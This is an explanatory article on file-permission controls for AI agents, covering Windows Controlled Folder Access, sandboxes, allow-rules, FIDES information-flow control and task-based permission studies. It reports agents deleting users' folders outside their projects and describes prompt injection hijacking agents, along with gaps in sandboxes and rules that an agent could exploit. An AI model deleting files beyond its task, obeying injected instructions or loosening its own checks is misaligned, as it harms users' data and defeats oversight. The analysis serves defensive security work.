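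It is unclear how reliably the containers enforce their limits. In June, Microsoft warned that some policies its software generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Windows also did not yet support a list of denied locations, so developers had no direct way to share a folder while excluding one file in it. The October release means Microsoft considers MXC ready for general use, but CodeReport Global cautions that the claims about enforcement are Microsoft's own, not an independent certification. How much protection the containers provide will depend largely on whether Microsoft treats an escape as a flaw it must fix, as it does for virtual machines, or as a limitation by design, as it does for Controlled Folder Access.

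MXC also has an audit mode, but MXC's developers warn that it disables the sandbox's security, according to CodeReport Global. A company that runs Controlled Folder Access in audit mode risks a ransomware attack during the audit, whereas a developer who audits an untrusted agent in MXC is certain to run untrusted code without protection. MXC's audit mode is therefore suitable only for code that the developer already trusts, or for a computer with no valuable data on it.

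### The cost of a sandbox

Controlled Folder Access makes its check at a point that would also work well for AI agents. The check should apply to the actual file operation, be outside the agent's control, and cover every way the agent can reach a file. An operating-system sandbox can meet these conditions. The harness's other checks are better suited to catching errors early and explaining them to the model.

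A sandbox also stops legitimate work. Building a program may involve downloading components, reading settings in the home folder and writing temporary files in several places, and a policy that omits any of these can make the build fail. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, some of the 41 reports about sandboxes were complaints of this kind. MXC's software kit reduces the problem by listing the installed tools and temporary folders that code commonly needs, but the developer still has to anticipate the rest. Microsoft says that process isolation may be "overly limiting" for agents that run many long-lived programs or need a desktop.

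Support also varies between computers. According to CodeReport Global, Microsoft supports process containers only on the 2024 update of Windows 11 and later. It advises developers to test each policy on the systems where it will run, because the different kinds of container do not all enforce the same restrictions. It also recommends that the software refuse to run the code if the necessary protection is missing. Refusing is the safe choice, but it makes the agent look broken to the user.

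Developers can make a sandbox less obstructive by allowing access to more folders, but this exposes more files to the agent's mistakes. If they allow access to too few, users may switch the sandbox off, as some people did with Controlled Folder Access.

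## Which programs are trusted, and why an agent does not fit the test

Once Windows trusts a program, Controlled Folder Access lets it change files in every protected folder. Windows bases this trust mainly on the program's record. That record is a poor guide to how an AI agent will behave, because an agent's behaviour depends largely on the instructions it receives, some of which may come from a stranger.

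### How Windows decides

According to Microsoft, Windows automatically trusts programs that are widespread in the user's organisation and have never shown behaviour deemed malicious. This test works against ransomware because a newly written sample has no record and starts out untrusted. It also blocks harmless programs that few people use, such as Ana's photo resizer.

Users cannot see the full list of trusted programs. Microsoft's *Customize controlled folder access* explains that the Windows Security app shows the programs someone has added by hand but not those Windows has added itself. Ana can therefore check her own exceptions, but she can't find out which other programs can change her files.

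To add a program by hand, an administrator specifies the location of its file. Windows trusts the program only in that location, so a copy in another folder stays blocked. The program has to restart before the permission takes effect. Organisations that use Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses, can also allow programs by the digital certificate the developer used to sign them.

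A program can lose its trusted status while it is running. Microsoft Office, for example, loads add-ins written by other companies, and malware can insert code into an ordinary program such as Notepad. Lawrence explains on text/plain that Defender therefore monitors the modules (separate pieces of code) that each running program loads. If a trusted program loads an untrusted module, Defender may treat the program as "tainted" and block its changes to protected files.

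### Script engines

A script engine, such as PowerShell or the Python interpreter, is a program that carries out instructions written as text. PowerShell comes with Windows and should easily pass a test of popularity, but Microsoft excludes script engines from automatic trust. Certificate-based exceptions do not apply to them either. For PowerShell to change protected files, an administrator has to add it to the list of allowed programs by hand.

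The exclusion makes sense because nobody can tell from PowerShell's record what its next script will do. If Windows trusted PowerShell, a criminal could write ransomware as a script and have PowerShell encrypt the files. The check for untrusted modules might not help, because PowerShell reads a script as text instead of loading it as a module.

Adding a script engine by hand opens the same gap. The condition *p* ∈ *T* in the Windows rule depends on the program, not the script, so trusting PowerShell means trusting every script that anyone runs with it. Users can easily do this without realising how much it allows. The example in Microsoft's instructions for adding a program is the Windows Command Prompt, which also runs scripts.

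### Renaming files in Documents

Suppose Ana has 200 scanned letters in her Documents folder, with names like scan001.pdf, and asks an agent to rename each one by date and sender. The agent can read the letters, because Controlled Folder Access does not restrict reading. It writes a PowerShell script to rename them, and the harness starts PowerShell to run it. Renaming a file counts as changing it, and PowerShell is not trusted, so Windows blocks the renaming. Trusting the harness would not help, because the request to rename the files comes from PowerShell.

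Ana can leave the task blocked and rename the letters herself, or she can add PowerShell to the list. If she adds it, the agent can rename the letters, but it can also delete her tax returns, and a malicious script from an email attachment can encrypt the whole folder. The exception remains until she removes it.

She has a few ways to limit the risk, none of them very good. She could remove the exception after each task, which takes administrator rights every time. In principle, she could copy PowerShell to another folder and trust only that copy, since the permission depends on location. That would block scripts from most other programs, but the agent could still run any script on all her protected files. If the harness has its own tool for renaming files, she could trust the harness instead, but then every instruction the agent follows through that tool gets the same access.

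Nobody appears to have published a case of Controlled Folder Access blocking an AI agent, but it may still happen. The feature is off by default, and a blocked agent may just report an ordinary permission error or try another method.

A block would have been welcome in the case described in *Critical incident*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor. A user reported that an agent had left its project and deleted the local Documents folder. A reply explained that Cursor's protection for files outside the project covers its editing tools but not terminal commands such as Remove-Item, PowerShell's command for deleting files. On Windows, those commands ran with all the user's permissions. If the agent used PowerShell, Controlled Folder Access would have stopped the deletion for the same reason it stops Ana's renaming.

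Microsoft has begun treating agents as a separate category in its business products. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) describes a preview that finds AI tools on an organisation's computers and helps protect a narrow range of agents from abuse.

### Allow-rules in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, face a similar choice when they write allow-rules, which let the agent run matching shell commands without an approval prompt. A narrow rule might permit one command that runs a project's tests, while a rule for Python permits any command that starts the Python interpreter and therefore lets the agent run any Python script it writes.

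Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole interpreters, which it describes as essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. If they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of all users did so. Either way, at least about a quarter of users had made the exception that Ana is considering, though a Claude Code rule applies only to the agent's commands and not to other programs on the computer.

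Carelessness is probably not the only reason users allow all Python commands. Python is useful to an agent because it can do almost anything, so a user who wants to stop answering prompts about it has no obvious narrower rule to write. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic now disregards interpreter-wide rules in that mode because they would let commands skip the check. The rules apply again when the user leaves the mode. Microsoft excludes script engines from automatic trust for a similar purpose.

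### The confused deputy

Trusting a program is also risky when someone else can influence how it uses its permissions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to its system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records.

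The compiler could save debugging information to any file a customer named. One customer gave it the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that file's folder, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources but could not specify to the operating system which one to use. It was supposed to use its own authority for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging information. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but this made the system more complicated, and some programs soon turned out to need more than two kinds of authority.

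Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

An agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection. One of Ana's letters might contain hidden instructions to delete the rest of the folder. The sender has no access to her computer, but the agent does. Controlled Folder Access cannot distinguish this deletion from one that Ana wanted, because it checks which program is making the change and not on whose behalf. Security researchers have used the same kind of trick with ordinary trusted programs to get past the Windows feature.

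Capabilities would limit the damage. If Ana gave the agent access to only the 200 letters, hidden text could still make it ruin them, but could not make it delete her tax returns.

The problem is harder to solve for agents than it was for the compiler. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own, so its programmers could have kept the two apart if the operating system had allowed it. A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this makes language models "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

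He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no privileges on Ana's computer, so the agent would have none there while handling a stranger's letter.

Developers cannot simply have agents ignore every instruction in a file. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents often need to pick up instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation. They compare this to a program loading new code while it runs. Web browsers do this constantly and manage the risk by tracking where each script came from and restricting what it can do. Agents lack reliable equivalents of either safeguard.

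Christodorescu and colleagues also explain why an agent is hard to vet in advance. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent in effect writes a new program for each request, so the permissions it needs are not known until the user makes the request.

### Separate accounts for agents

One possible fix is to give each agent its own Windows account, as MXC's session isolation does. Windows can then apply different rules to the agent and distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). A user can share files with an agent's account much as they would with a family member who uses the same computer.

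OpenAI also uses separate accounts for its Codex agent on Windows. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that this was partly because rules based on a program's location were too coarse. OpenAI wanted to block internet access for commands the agent ran, but a firewall rule for python.exe would block every run of the program, not only the one the agent had started. Codex therefore creates two Windows accounts for its commands, one that the firewall blocks from the internet and one that it does not.

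Codex restricts file changes by attaching an additional identity to each command. Windows allows a change only if both the account running the command and this identity have permission. Codex gives the identity permission to change the project folder and any other folders the user has listed, except for a few subfolders, such as those containing version history and Codex's own settings.

This approach would solve Ana's problem by letting PowerShell rename her letters when the agent started it, without giving every other script the same access. Controlled Folder Access has no exception of this kind.

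But an account does not separate good instructions from bad ones. If Ana asks the agent to rename her letters and hidden text in one of them asks it to delete the rest, the agent receives both requests under the same account, with the same permissions. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) acknowledges this risk. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a signature from a trusted source, so that it can block those that turn out to be malicious. This also bases trust on the program, and a properly signed agent can still read a letter that contains malicious instructions.

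### Information-flow control

Information-flow control, developed in the 1970s, tracks where data came from and limits what it can influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, finds that defences for agents increasingly rely on information-flow control.

One of the best-tested versions for agents is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the model produces from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. Before the harness runs a tool call with real consequences, such as a payment, it checks the labels. If *C* is the set of everything the model has read so far, the basic rule is:

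allow(call) ⇔ (the call is not consequential) or (every item in *C* is trusted)

In FIDES, a trusted agent becomes tainted when it reads untrusted text, much as a trusted program in Windows becomes tainted when it loads an untrusted module. FIDES also labels data by who may read it, so the harness can stop an agent from sending private information to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

#### Hiding untrusted text

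The basic rule alone would make an agent nearly useless for Ana's task, since the agent could not rename anything once it had read a stranger's letter. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container, and shows the main model only the name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model to extract something from it. The second model has no tools, so it cannot act even if the text misleads it.

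For Ana's letters, the second model would find the date and sender, and a renaming tool would use the result without passing it to the main model. Hidden text in a letter could produce a wrong file name, but it could not make the agent delete the folder. The renaming tool would still need to reject any name that would move the letter somewhere else.

When the main model needs to know what the text contains to choose its next step, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

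#### Results and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, they compared FIDES with a basic agent that read everything directly. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

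| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES even though it hides text, because the main model could still open a variable and read what was inside. Hiding text recovered some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them.

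Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o made mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks this way.

Other tasks failed because FIDES worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the payment once the agent had read it. A better model would not change this. The same would happen if Ana asked an agent to do everything on a list from a colleague, unless she could mark the list as trusted.

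*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, argues that comparisons with an unrestricted agent exaggerate how much security restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. The researchers note that real agents usually ask for approval before consequential actions, so they measured how many tasks an agent could complete without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks on its own, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own version, Prudentia, which tells the model about the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, completed 59.1%.

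Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If a colleague's list has ten items, Ana can endorse the list once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsing the list is a much narrower decision than trusting PowerShell because it covers only one text, but it relies on Ana to notice any malicious instruction in the list.

#### Use with personal files

In May 2026 Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) includes an example where a file-writing tool will not run if the agent has read untrusted text. A single untrusted item affects the rest of the agent's run unless the developer hides or removes it.

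Developers must label each source of data, and the software treats anything without a label as trusted. This is the opposite of default deny, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change. Personal files are particularly hard to label. Ana's Documents folder holds both her own notes and letters from strangers, so a file's location does not determine whether an agent should trust it.

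Information-flow control also does nothing about an agent's own mistakes, which were far more common than prompt injection in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. If the agent that deleted Matt Shumer's home folder had read only trusted text, FIDES would have allowed the deletion.

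## Which folders are covered, and an agent's need for broad access

Limiting the files an agent can change reduces the damage from its own mistakes and from prompt injection. Controlled Folder Access sets this limit with a list of protected folders, mostly those holding personal files. The list works against ransomware because an unknown program seldom has a good reason to change someone's letters or photos. An agent often does, because people ask agents to sort, rename and summarise those files.

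### The protected-folder list

By default, Controlled Folder Access protects each user's Documents, Pictures, Videos, Music and Favorites folders, and the shared Public Documents, Pictures, Videos and Music folders. It also protects the boot sectors, which the computer uses to start up. Microsoft mentions downloads in its general description of the feature, but its list of protected folders includes neither Downloads nor the Desktop, where many people keep files they are working on.

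An administrator can add other folders, including network folders, and Windows also protects their subfolders. Each entry has to be a specific location because Microsoft does not support wildcards (symbols that stand for any text). Ana could add D:\Taxes, but she could not use a single entry to protect every folder called Taxes.

Nobody can remove the default folders from the protected list. If Ana wants an agent to file letters in Documents, she has to either allow the program the agent uses, which also gives that program access to every other protected folder, or turn off Controlled Folder Access.

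Ana could also copy the letters to a new folder, such as C:\AgentWork. An untrusted program could then change the copies but not the originals. This suits a task with a known set of files, although she would have to copy the results back herself. The originals are protected only if Windows does not already trust the agent's program, which Ana cannot check.

### Folder consent for agents in Windows

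Microsoft has a separate permission system for agents that run in an "agent workspace", a Windows session with its own account. The feature is in preview and off by default, and an administrator turns it on for all users of the computer. An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Four of these are among the folders that Controlled Folder Access protects from unknown programs by default.

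Microsoft's early documentation implied that turning the feature on would automatically give agents access to the six folders. Windows Latest, a news site, asked the company about this, and on 5 December 2025 Microsoft revised the documentation to describe a consent step. Windows now asks the user for consent when an agent requests access to the folders. In each agent's settings, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

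The choice applies to all six folders at once. Windows Latest's reviewer wanted to give two of Microsoft's agents, Researcher and Analyst, permanent access to Documents, but would have had to give them access to the other five folders as well. The same permission also covers both reading and writing, so an agent that only needs to look through Ana's photos can delete them.

Microsoft writes in its principles for these features that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permanent permission to read and change six folders is none of these. Microsoft has promised more granular controls before the feature's general release.

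The consent step also doesn't cover folders that are open to every account on the computer, such as the Public folders, so an agent's account can reach those without asking. And the step applies only to agents in the workspace. If Ana starts an agent in her own session, it can reach whatever she can, unless its developer has restricted it.

### Changes since the preview

Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) announced a broader plan, in which Windows will prompt users when any app tries to access sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone, as smartphones do. Users will be able to see which apps have access and withdraw it. Microsoft expects AI agents to meet higher standards of transparency too. It plans to introduce the changes in phases, starting with showing people how their apps and agents behave.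 It has not said whether users will be able to give permission for individual folders.

Part of this plan appeared in test versions of Windows 11 in August 2026, but it did not cover files. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) found separate switches for each desktop program's access to the camera, microphone and location. Previously, one switch covered all traditional desktop programs, so blocking Chrome from using the microphone also blocked Discord. Microsoft's notes for a later test version, summarised in Pureinfotech's *Build 26340.9233 for Windows 11 26H2 updates AutoPlay dialog and privacy*, confirm the change.

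Windows researcher Rafael Rivera, cited by Windows Latest, questioned how useful the new switches are if the checks run inside the program and Windows stores the answers in the user's own settings. An agent running under the user's account might be able to change those settings, just as it might edit its harness's rules.

Access to files is also harder to control with an on/off switch than access to a camera. A video-calling program's need for the camera rarely changes, but whether an agent needs a given folder depends on what the user has just asked it to do. Microsoft's documentation of agents' folder access notes no revision after December 2025, so the six folders still appear to be allowed or denied together.

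### Folder permissions on macOS

macOS asks for consent separately for each app and each of several locations, including Desktop, Documents, Downloads, removable drives and network drives. A Mac user can therefore let an agent into Downloads and keep it out of Documents. These prompts alerted the Cursor user whose agent had begun searching the whole home folder.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* reports tests of these permissions on macOS 26.4, using a small app built for the purpose. In the tests, macOS controlled read access to Desktop, Documents and Downloads, which is roughly the reverse of Controlled Folder Access.

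A Mac user can also give an app access by choosing a folder in the standard window for opening files. macOS treats the choice as consent and does not ask again. This resembles the capability that Hardy wanted for the compiler, because one action both identifies the folder and gives permission to use it. This approach could work well for agents, since Ana could pick the folders for a task as she describes it.

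The tests also showed that access given this way does not appear in the Mac's privacy settings and overrides them, so the settings can show that an app has no access to a folder while the app is reading it. The Eclectic Light Company suggests that restarting the Mac may be the only practical way to cancel the access. An agent may run for hours after its user has forgotten which folders they chose, so the user needs to be able to see and withdraw each permission.

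### Project folders and protected paths

Coding agents usually start with a folder to work in, not a list of folders to avoid. Claude Code uses the project folder as its working directory, and the user can add others. One of its modes automatically accepts edits inside these folders.

Claude Code makes an exception for certain protected paths, such as .git, which holds a project's version history, and .claude, which holds Claude Code's own settings. Codex has similar exceptions. These are the closest equivalent to the Windows list. They make sense because, as with that list, few tasks require an agent to edit the protected folders directly, so protecting them rarely interferes with its work. Damage there could be serious, because the user might lose the means of undoing other mistakes or the agent might loosen its own restrictions. A fixed list can therefore work for agents too, but it should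 cover settings, login details and backups, which agents rarely need to change, before Documents and Pictures.

Claude Code also lets users write separate rules for reading and editing particular files. A rule can allow access, deny it or require an approval prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a rule that allows editing in one subfolder cannot override a rule that denies it in the whole folder. This prevents careless exceptions, but it means Ana could not deny edits throughout Documents and then allow them in Documents\Expenses. Permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, but Claude Code can save permission to run a shell command for future sessions.

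Detailed rules are easy to get wrong. Claude Code checks file changes against rules that begin with "Edit". If a user writes a folder rule that begins with "Write" instead, Claude Code accepts it but does not apply it to edits. Claude Code also measures a path that starts with a single slash from a folder associated with the settings file, not from the top of the disk as most programmers would expect. In either case, the user might believe a folder is protected when it is not. The six-folder permission in Windows is crude, but few people would misunderstand it.

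Even a correct rule does not cover a script that opens files by itself, for which Anthropic recommends a sandbox.

### Gathering receipts

Suppose Ana asks an agent to gather last year's receipts from Documents and Downloads into one spreadsheet. She has 3,000 files in Documents and 500 in Downloads, and 60 of these 3,500 files are receipts. Her Desktop holds another 100 files, and Pictures, Music and Videos hold 6,400 in total, so the six folders contain 10,000 files.

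The agent can rule out some files by name, but it has to open any with names like scan017.pdf, so it may need to read up to 3,500 files. It needs to create one file, the spreadsheet, and does not need to change or delete any existing file.

| Arrangement | What the agent could read | Existing files it could change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | Up to 3,500 files | None |
| Controlled Folder Access, program not trusted | All 10,000 | 600, in Downloads and on the Desktop |
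| Controlled Folder Access, program trusted | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |
| Windows consent for agents | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |
| macOS consent for Documents and Downloads | The 3,500 in those folders, but not the Desktop | The folder permissions mainly control reading |
| Claude Code, accepting edits in both folders | At least the 3,500 in those folders | The 3,500, apart from protected paths |
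| Separate read and write permissions in a sandbox | 3,500 | None, if the agent saves to a new, empty folder |

Controlled Folder Access does better than might be expected if Windows does not trust the program. The agent could read every receipt and save the spreadsheet in Downloads, though Windows would stop it from saving in Documents. It could not change Ana's letters and tax returns, but it could still change the 500 files in Downloads.

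Trusting the program and using Microsoft's consent system for agents do worst. To create one spreadsheet, Ana would have to give the agent permission to change or delete 10,000 files, most of them in folders she never mentioned.

The example suggests that when an agent needs broad access, it often needs only to read the files. Separate permissions for reading and writing, such as the read-only and read-write lists in Microsoft Execution Containers, would then remove most of the danger to them. Other tasks require broad permission to make changes. When Ana asked for 200 letters to be renamed, the agent needed to change all of them, and a coding agent may have to edit any file in a project. Finer distinctions between operations would help with these tasks too. Renaming a letter, for example, does not require permission to delete it or change its text.

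### A rule that depends on the task

The Windows rule depends on the operation *o*, the file *f* and the program *p*. For an agent, it should also depend on the task *t*. Let *L*(*p*) be the set of operations on files that the program may perform whatever the task, and let *N*(*t*) be the set that the task needs. Then:

allow(*o*, *f*, *p*, *t*) ⇔ (*o*, *f*) ∈ *L*(*p*) and (*o*, *f*) ∈ *N*(*t*)

For the receipts task, *N*(*t*) includes reading any file in Documents or Downloads, and creating and editing the new spreadsheet. The agent can't delete a tax return because that action is not in *N*(*t*), even if the agent's program is allowed to delete files for other tasks. The permissions expire when the task ends.

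Controlled Folder Access applies only the limit *L*(*p*). It has no equivalent of *N*(*t*), so in effect it treats every task as needing everything.

The difficulty lies in working out *N*(*t*). Any real system has to use an estimate, *G*(*t*), which can be wrong in two ways:

over-granted = *G*(*t*) \ *N*(*t*)  
under-granted = *N*(*t*) \ *G*(*t*)

Here the symbol "\" means the items in the first set that are not in the second. Over-granting exposes files for no benefit, while under-granting stops the agent from finishing or leads it to finish badly. If the estimate left out Downloads, the agent might produce a tidy spreadsheet that was missing a third of the receipts, and Ana might not notice.

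Ana could make the estimate herself by selecting folders, a developer could write it in advance, or another model could predict it from her request. The estimate should not rely on text from the files the agent will read, because hidden instructions in a file could then widen the agent's permissions.

Even a perfect estimate would not protect files that the agent must change to do its task. Tighter limits would help most against harm outside the project folder, which occurred in 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues studied.

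### An evaluation of task-based permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested whether a small model can predict the permissions a task needs. Noyan argues that companies give employees permissions by role because adjusting them for each task would take too much work. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions in a fraction of a second.

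#### Design

Noyan used 600 tasks that a language model wrote for a fictional company with six departments. The model also labelled each task with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading a database, reading an uploaded file and sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels matched the model's almost perfectly. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

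The system grants a permission only if the department is allowed to have it and the model predicts that the task needs it. A final set of rules removes dangerous combinations of permissions.

To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The weights add up to 31, the total for an agent that holds every permission all the time. The main measure is the share of this total that each method removes.

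#### Results

| Method | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model's prediction only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

A model that predicted permissions from the task removed about three times as much as department-based limits did. The share removed is not enough to judge a method, since a system that granted nothing would score 100%. After the model's predictions, an average task still held permissions with a total weight of about 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary.

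The larger problem was under-granting, which affected 21% of tasks. Someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day could expect about two to fail or need extra permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that for practical use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and the model's grants of each permission should be correct at least 90% of the time, averaged across permissions. None of the settings met both conditions.

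Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions. At the same settings, it granted too few permissions on 11% of tasks, compared with RoBERTa-large's 21%, but granted unnecessary permissions on 42%, compared with 23%. A current model might do better on both measures.

Noyan doubts that a better model would solve the whole problem, because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary risk. A model that grants it for a harmless query also exposes the sensitive records. Permission to read Documents is also too coarse if the folder holds both receipts and medical letters.

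The results support the general approach, but they are only indirect evidence about personal files. The 15 permissions mostly concern tools and company systems, and the study did not test access to particular folders. An employee's tasks may also be more predictable than Ana's. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study does not measure how easily an attacker could obtain extra permissions. Noyan warns that the model would grant too many permissions if someone tampered with the task description.

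### Objections to task-based permissions

#### Needs that emerge during the work

An agent may not know what it needs until it has started. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which is probably what the user would want. Similarly, Ana's agent might find a note in Documents saying that she photographed some of her receipts. Those photos would be in Pictures, a folder she did not mention.

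An agent can start with narrow permissions and request more as needed. YoloFS, for example, lets users grant permissions while the agent works. But the agent may have read hidden instructions before it makes a request, so the request may come from an attacker.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider a similar problem that arises when a user gives an agent a follow-up task. Clearing everything the agent has read and working out its permissions again would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. They treat safely changing an agent's permissions while it holds untrusted text as an open research question.

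Noyan's system avoids the problem by fixing the permissions before the agent starts, but this means the agent more often lacks permissions it needs. Noyan contrasts it with Conseca, which produces a policy each time an agent attempts an action. Such a system can adapt to new needs, but a compromised agent has more opportunity to influence it.

Some requests are also riskier than others. If Ana's agent asks to read Pictures to find receipts, a mistaken approval cannot destroy the photos, though reading has its own risks. A request to delete files there should seem unreasonable both to Ana and to a model that has seen only her original request. Many late requests will probably be to read files, so a system could make those easier to approve than requests to change files.

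#### Fixed policies

A simpler alternative is to choose one policy and keep it. The trouble is that a fixed policy has to serve many tasks. If it is never to block any of the tasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it must permit everything that any of them needs:

*G* ⊇ *N*(*t*₁) ∪ *N*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *N*(*t*ₙ)

Suppose Ana also uses the agent to rename photos and to clear old files out of Downloads. A policy that permits all these tasks lets the agent delete files from Downloads while it is gathering receipts. The more varied her tasks, the closer the policy comes to permitting everything. A narrower policy would block some of her tasks. Noyan's department limits, an example of a fixed policy, left 72% of the risk-weighted permissions in place.

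Task-based permissions reduce this conflict, but fixed limits are still useful when the model's prediction is badly wrong. If someone tricked the model into granting everything, the fixed limit *L*(*p*) would still keep the agent away from login details and backups. In Noyan's test, adding the department limits to the model's predictions removed only another 0.2 percentage points, and did so by taking away permissions that two of the tasks needed. A limit on files that almost no task needs can be strict without blocking much work.

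#### Permissions that combine

Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. Agents can pass work to each other, approve each other's requests and write files that other agents read, so checking each agent's permissions separately can miss what the agents can do as a group.

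Suppose Ana has a second agent, the payments agent, that reads the finished spreadsheet and reimburses her from a business account. A false receipt in Downloads could lead the receipts agent to add a false row, and the payments agent could then reimburse her for it. This could happen even though the receipts agent cannot make payments and the payments agent never opens a stranger's file.

Parisel proposes "least autonomy" as an addition to least privilege. The method looks for pairs of agents that can influence each other, either because one can write to a place that the other can read or because they can communicate directly. It then measures how far apart their permissions are in a tree of the organisation's resources. For actions *a* and *b*, the distance is:

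*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If Ana's files and her bank account share only the top of the tree, *D* is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. Two folders inside the same branch at depth 2 would be at most about 0.06 apart. With an example threshold of 0.25, the method would flag the link between the receipts agent and the payments agent, but not one between two agents that work only in those folders.

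Parisel's method looks for risky combinations before anyone deploys the agents, but a flagged link does not prove that harm will follow. The paper illustrates the method with a worked example rather than a trial on real agents. Someone also has to map the resources and choose the threshold, which a security team might do but Ana probably would not.

A more direct response is to ban particular combinations of permissions, and Noyan tested three rules that do this. One removes an agent's ability to send web requests if it can also read the database, except in the department that needs both. The rules had no effect when the model's predictions were in use, because the model never granted a forbidden combination. Without the model, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

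Most of these blocks were unnecessary, since 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules removed permissions before the task began, based on what the department could do. A better system would refuse one permission only after the agent had used the other, much as FIDES restricts an agent based on what it has already read. Noyan recommends this approach but has not tested it, because that would require a live agent carrying out the tasks.

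## Reading and remote data, which a write filter does not cover

Controlled Folder Access blocks untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders but lets them read those files. Microsoft's documentation describes it as "only allowing trusted apps to access protected folders", which sounds broader. The feature also doesn't protect remote data, such as messages in an online mail account or records in a company's database. Both gaps matter more for AI agents than for most programs, because agents read many files and often use online services.

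Leaving reads unrestricted was a reasonable choice in 2017. Ransomware did its damage by encrypting files, and restricting reads too would probably have caused many more false blocks, since search tools, photo viewers and backup programs read files they never change.

### Data theft by ransomware groups

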